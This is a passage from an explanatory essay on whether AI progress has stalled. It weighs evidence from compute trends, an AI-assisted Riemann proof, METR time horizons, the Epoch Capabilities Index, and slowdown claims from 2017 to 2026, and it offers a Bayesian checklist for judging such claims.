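Observers in 2014 had no such chart. The earliest study of the faster trend that Sevilla and colleagues mention dates from 2018 and covers only 15 programs. Even with hindsight it is hard to say when the change happened, because their collection has just 19 programs from before 2010. In 2021 a researcher named Lyzhov misread the trend, arguing that growth had stalled because GPT-3, the most demanding program of 2020, had needed only 1.5 times as much computation as a 2017 successor of AlphaGo. Sevilla and colleagues replied that such studies included too few programs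 and mixed exceptionally large ones with ordinary ones.

More computation helps only if a program has something to learn from. In 2014 the best results depended on examples that people had labelled by hand, and nobody had labelled examples of common sense. Language models did not need labels, because they could try to predict each word in a text and then check the prediction against the actual word. By the time programs could solve the schemas, the largest models had trained on about half a trillion words. Few people in 2014 seem to have expected that a program would learn so much else from predicting words.

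The resulting networks were also general. The networks of 2014 did one task each, but one language model can translate, answer questions and write programs. Similarly, DeepMind's AlphaZero used a single design to master Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, given only the rules. Hanson's survey had asked about each field separately, as if analogy, language and reasoning would each have to advance on its own, but a general method could advance many fields at once.

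Machines can pass people quickly once they get close. According to Brundage, programs that played Atari games were near human level only briefly, around 2014 and 2015. By early 2016, their average score was about six times the human score. An observer who saw how far a program was below human level could easily have overestimated how long it would stay below it.

### Has a machine created a new explanation?

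David Deutsch's standard for general intelligence was the ability to create new explanations, and people can reasonably disagree about whether a machine has met it.

The best evidence is the Riemann proof. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Mathematicians had worked on the problem for 167 years, so Claude can't simply have copied the answer from its training text. The method also resembles the one Deutsch took from Popper. Somebody proposes a step, and the checking program rejects it if it doesn't follow.

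An example from biology is weaker. Hassabis describes an AI "co-scientist" that analysed decades of research and arrived at a hypothesis explaining how microbes resist drugs, but scientists at Imperial College London had already spent years developing the same hypothesis.

The case against starts from the difference between knowing that something is true and knowing why. Alpöge tried to turn the Lean code into a proof people could read. The result ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Romero reports that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Romero concludes that we now know the hypothesis is true but not the "hows" or "whys". This fits what Thore Husfeldt told Hanson in 2017, that work on explanations people can understand had covered less than 0.5% of the distance to human ability.

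Alpöge also guided much of the search, leading it from a simpler mathematical setting to one in which two ideas might work together. Hassabis, who runs DeepMind and has good reason to praise its work, wrote in March 2026 that "true original invention will require something more" than AlphaGo's surprising moves. He would want a machine to invent a game as deep as Go, not just a new way of playing it.

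A proof that runs to a quarter of a million unreadable pages can still contain a good idea, and Alpöge understood Claude's suggestion well enough to say that it was crucial. So a machine has probably contributed a new idea to an explanation, on a problem that people had chosen and partly mapped out. Deutsch asked for more than this. He wanted a program that could create explanations in any subject, as people do. But training with rewards and punishments helped produce the models of 2026, so his comparison of such methods to balancing the bodily humours is now very hard to defend.

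## How to judge a claim that AI has stalled

People went on claiming that AI had stalled after 2014, and the earlier disputes suggest how to check a new claim. The two sides often meant different things by the word, chose their evidence after seeing it, or compared programs with promises instead of with earlier programs. Seven steps guard against most of this:

1. Say which of the four claims you are testing: that abilities have stopped improving, that they improve more slowly, that they aren't moving towards general intelligence, or that they fall short of promises. One score can refute the first and have no bearing on the last.
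2. Fix the measure and the period before looking at the scores. Go programs once went three years without improving against strong teenage players, in the middle of three decades of steady gains. Anyone free to choose the period afterwards could have announced a stall.
3. Compare the rate of progress with the earlier rate. A field can miss an absurd target while it is speeding up.
4. If a score is flat, check how much room the test has left. A program that goes from 97% to 98% gains only one point but removes a third of its errors. Near zero, a flat score may only mean that the test is too hard to register partial progress.
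5. Name the fields in advance and report on all of them. In 2014 image recognition alone would have suggested a boom, and robotic grasping alone a near standstill.
6. Allow for the lag between an ability and its use. Productivity may take years to respond, so this year's figures are weak evidence about this year's programs.
7. Ask what each side would have predicted. A finding that both sides expected can't favour either of them.

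### Putting numbers on the last step

Bayes' rule turns the last step into arithmetic:

new odds of a stall = old odds × P(finding if AI has stalled) / P(finding if it hasn't)

The numbers in this example are invented. Someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that AI's abilities have stopped improving or slowed sharply, and then learns two things.

| Finding | Probability if stalled | Probability if not | Odds of a stall afterwards | Chance of a stall |
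|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| No machine passed test X in five years | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.29 to 1 | 56% |
| Errors halved twice in four years | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.129 to 1 | 11% |

The failure on test X barely raises the odds that AI had stalled, because hard tests often go unpassed for years even when a field is doing well. The falling error rate lowers those odds tenfold, because such a fall would be very surprising during a stall.

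The same arithmetic shows why the fields have to be named in advance. Suppose an enthusiast looked through ten unrelated tests and reported only the best result. Even in a stall, the chance that errors halved twice on at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Without a stall, such a result is nearly certain. Finding one therefore shifts the odds against a stall by a factor of only 2.5, which leaves the chance of a stall at 34% instead of 11%.

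The answer also depends on which claim is being judged. A sceptic like Deutsch might expect errors to keep halving whether or not AI is moving towards general intelligence. He would then consider the halving equally probable in both cases, so seeing it would not change his odds.

### Task lengths and capability scores

By 2017, models' scores on ImageNet were close to the maximum, so researchers needed measures that could keep rising. The best known is the 50% time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and had models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes in half its attempts.

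METR's original method fits a curve for each model:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂(*t*)

Here *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the time a person needs. A higher *α* means a more capable model, and *β* sets how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the *t* at which *p* is one half. It was about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 110 minutes for OpenAI's later model o3. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast episode, gives 4 hours and 50 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

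Kwa and colleagues found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which means it grew by a factor of 3.3 a year. After METR revised its estimates in early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put the doubling time for recent models at about three and a half months, or a factor of roughly ten a year.

A model with a one-hour horizon can't necessarily be trusted with an hour's work. If *β* were 0.6, for example, a model with a 50% horizon of one hour would have an 80% horizon of only 12 minutes. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out this gap, and also that a computer could score all of METR's tasks. Developers can train models most easily on tasks of that kind.

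The unit is also uneven. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for models as 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. As models moved through the easier range, progress would have seemed to speed up without the models becoming much more capable. This can't explain fast growth among the leading models of 2025, which were already past that range.

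The human completion times are also uncertain. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timing and used an expert's estimate instead. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. This is reassuring for anyone testing for a stall, because a stall is a claim about the rate of progress.

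A more serious complaint is that the tasks are too tidy. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark-based estimates with OpenAI's and Google's figures on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart had implied. Four months is short, but ErnestScribbler's check doesn't answer this objection, which is about how fast the horizons grow as well as how long they are.

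METR stopped adding to its original chart in May 2026. That November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' abilities were also getting harder to measure. The tasks in METR's new set are longer and more open-ended. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of these tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

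The main alternative is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. It combines many benchmarks by jointly estimating how able each model is and how hard each benchmark is. When models have nearly solved one benchmark, harder ones can continue the scale. But the scores have no everyday meaning. OpenAI's GPT-4o scores 127 and o3 scores 149, and nobody can say what a person would notice from that 22-point difference, whereas people can picture a two-hour task.

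An index can't be more reliable than the benchmarks it combines, and many benchmarks are poor. Mantell and Stewart (October 2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on eight benchmarks that Epoch AI had examined. One passed, three were flawed, and four came with too little information to judge.

Good scores can also overstate how much work a model can do. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models 11 tasks from their organisation, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and judged the results as they would a colleague's. The best models met 65% of the requirements.

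### Stall claims from 2017 to 2025

In November 2017 a group that included Erik Brynjolfsson published the AI Index, a collection of figures on the field. Its measures included job postings, start-ups, contributors to open-source projects, and benchmark results in vision, language and games. Brynjolfsson told MIT Technology Review, for its article *Progress in AI isn’t as Impressive as You Might Think* (2017), that there had been real breakthroughs but that "we are a long way from artificial general intelligence". The headline is about progress, but his remark was about the distance still to go, which can be large even when a field is moving fast.

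The article also quoted the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, who thought AI was in a bubble and wondered whether it would burst or gently deflate, but it had done neither nine years later.

Two months after the index, Marcus (2018) wrote in *Deep Learning* that the method "may well be approaching a wall". He quoted François Chollet, a researcher at Google, who thought that vision and speech had entered "diminishing returns territory" in 2016 and 2017. This was a fair description of progress on ImageNet, but the winning program already made fewer than half as many errors as the better human labeller, which left little room for improvement on that test.

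Marcus's own evidence was about how easily programs broke. Sixteen programs that answered questions about a passage got 75% right on average. When researchers added one misleading sentence to the passage, the average fell to 36%. Another program, which had learned to play the video game Breakout by bouncing a ball with a paddle, failed when the paddle was at a slightly different height.

These are good tests, and they show that the programs of 2017 had learned something shallower than their scores suggested. But they measure the programs at only one point in time. Marcus had no earlier results to show that programs were becoming robust more slowly than before, and he didn't say what score would count as hitting the wall.

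He did describe abilities that deep learning lacked, which makes his case easier to check than most. People can learn a new word from a single definition. His example was "schmister", a sister over 10 but under 21, and he wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning abstractions this way. Language models now do it routinely. His claim that deep learning would need help from other techniques has held up better. Alpöge and Claude, for example, wrote their proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, which checks each step by fixed rules rather than with a neural network.

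In a 2019 essay for The Gradient, Marcus warned that broken promises about chatbots, medical diagnosis and driverless cars could bring on another AI winter. He was right that driverless cars were many years off outside limited conditions. The winter didn't come, and within about three years chatbots could converse on almost any subject. The essay also lists questions to ask about any new result, such as how general it is, which humans the machine was compared with, and whether readers can try it themselves. Asking them would have exposed a published "interview" with the language model GPT-2, for which a journalist had picked each answer from five options. The questions help readers judge a single result, but not how fast AI is progressing.

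Another argument for a slowdown came from the cost of computing. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) concluded that important benchmark milestones would become impossible "if current trajectories hold", because deep learning needed more and more computation while hardware was improving more slowly. That conclusion depended on those trends continuing, but the paper also predicted that researchers would turn to more efficient methods, and companies proved willing to spend far more than before.

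Marcus warned of a wall again in 2022, some months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. METR's series, which begins in 2019, covers the years after both warnings and shows time horizons doubling throughout.

#### The slowdown reports of late 2024

In November 2024, news outlets reported that the leading companies were getting less than they had hoped from larger models. Judging these reports requires knowing that they were about pretraining, the first of two main stages in training a language model, in which the model learns to predict text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever led to good answers.

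Two years later, OpenAI published figures that gave their claim some support. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the company's models barely improved at predicting text between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model that predicted text better, so bigger pretraining runs still worked.

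Yet abilities were rising quickly. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting text, and much of the 22-point gap between them on Epoch AI's index came from reinforcement learning. o3 was one of the new "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI later found that progress had sped up around the time these models arrived.

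One of the four measures in that analysis, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, but progress on it hadn't slowed either. It is a set of programming problems on which models get only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggested that recent training had not prepared them for such conditions. So the reports described a real slowdown in one stage of training at about the time AI as a whole was speeding up.

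#### The disappointment with GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many people were disappointed because they had expected a leap like the one to GPT-4. Comparing a model with expectations is a poor way to detect a stall. METR had tested GPT-5 before its release, but METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) presents that work mainly as an assessment of whether the model could cause a catastrophic loss of control.

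Frequent releases had also made each step look smaller. If horizons double every seven months, a model that comes out four months after its predecessor has a horizon only 1.5 times as long. GPT-5 came out about four months after o3 but 29 months after GPT-4, and over 29 months the same trend gives an 18-fold gain.

Claude Opus 4.5 followed in November 2025. Its horizon was about 2.6 times that of o3, which had come out seven months before, a doubling every five months. Anyone who took the reception of GPT-5 as a sign of a slowdown would have been proved wrong within a few months.

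### The pace in late 2026

The figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 give the most striking evidence of acceleration. They record log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, which Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words, and we look up the probability it gave to "chocolate". Doing this for every word, or piece of a word, in a long text gives:

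loss = −(1/*n*) × [ln P(word 1) + ln P(word 2) + … + ln P(word *n*)]

OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on the same sample of its own code. A lower loss means better predictions. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for METR, fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The typical (geometric mean) probability that a model gave to the correct next word therefore grew by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

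The factor of seven is uncertain. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR gets a factor of four to ten depending on how it fits the lines. The ratio is large partly because OpenAI's earlier progress on this measure was slow. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admitted the sample of code was small.

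Even if the figures are right, there is a less dramatic explanation. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved its problems. Its models would then have gained two years of research almost at once, along with computing power that the company had not been using for pretraining. If so, the steep line shows OpenAI catching up and should flatten again. If pretraining has really become faster, the models of 2027 should stay on the line. The points so far fit both explanations.

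Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's broader index nor a similar one from METR shows a matching break in early 2026. Three METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use a longer answer to work through a problem, so abilities can rise while loss stays flat, or the reverse. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made a related point when he published his company's loss curve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's.

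The other evidence for acceleration comes from METR's study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded that AI abilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative, and that much of the evidence had several plausible readings.

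In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread opened in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist offers a rival reading that needs no private data, based on looking at each company's models separately on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic's gain might come from adopting large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did, rather than from AI doing the research. On both readings, progress in 2026 is at least as fast as before, but they differ on whether it will keep accelerating.

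On the other side, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reported in October that models had failed to match a recent human discovery. The discovery was a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its past mistakes. Epoch AI asked models that had never seen the paper describing it to invent something that worked as well. After experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain.

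This result is evidence against the idea that AI can already run AI research without people. It is much weaker evidence of a stall, because it concerns one technique and there is no score from 2024 or 2025 to compare it with. A model that reached 15% might be the first to make any progress.

Another of Epoch AI's tests shows how suddenly a low score can change. Models play the same board game ten times to see whether they get better with practice. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that two versions of Google's Gemini 4 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were the first to improve substantially. Nilsson had wanted his educable systems to learn on the job, though improving over ten rounds of a board game is still far from learning a trade.
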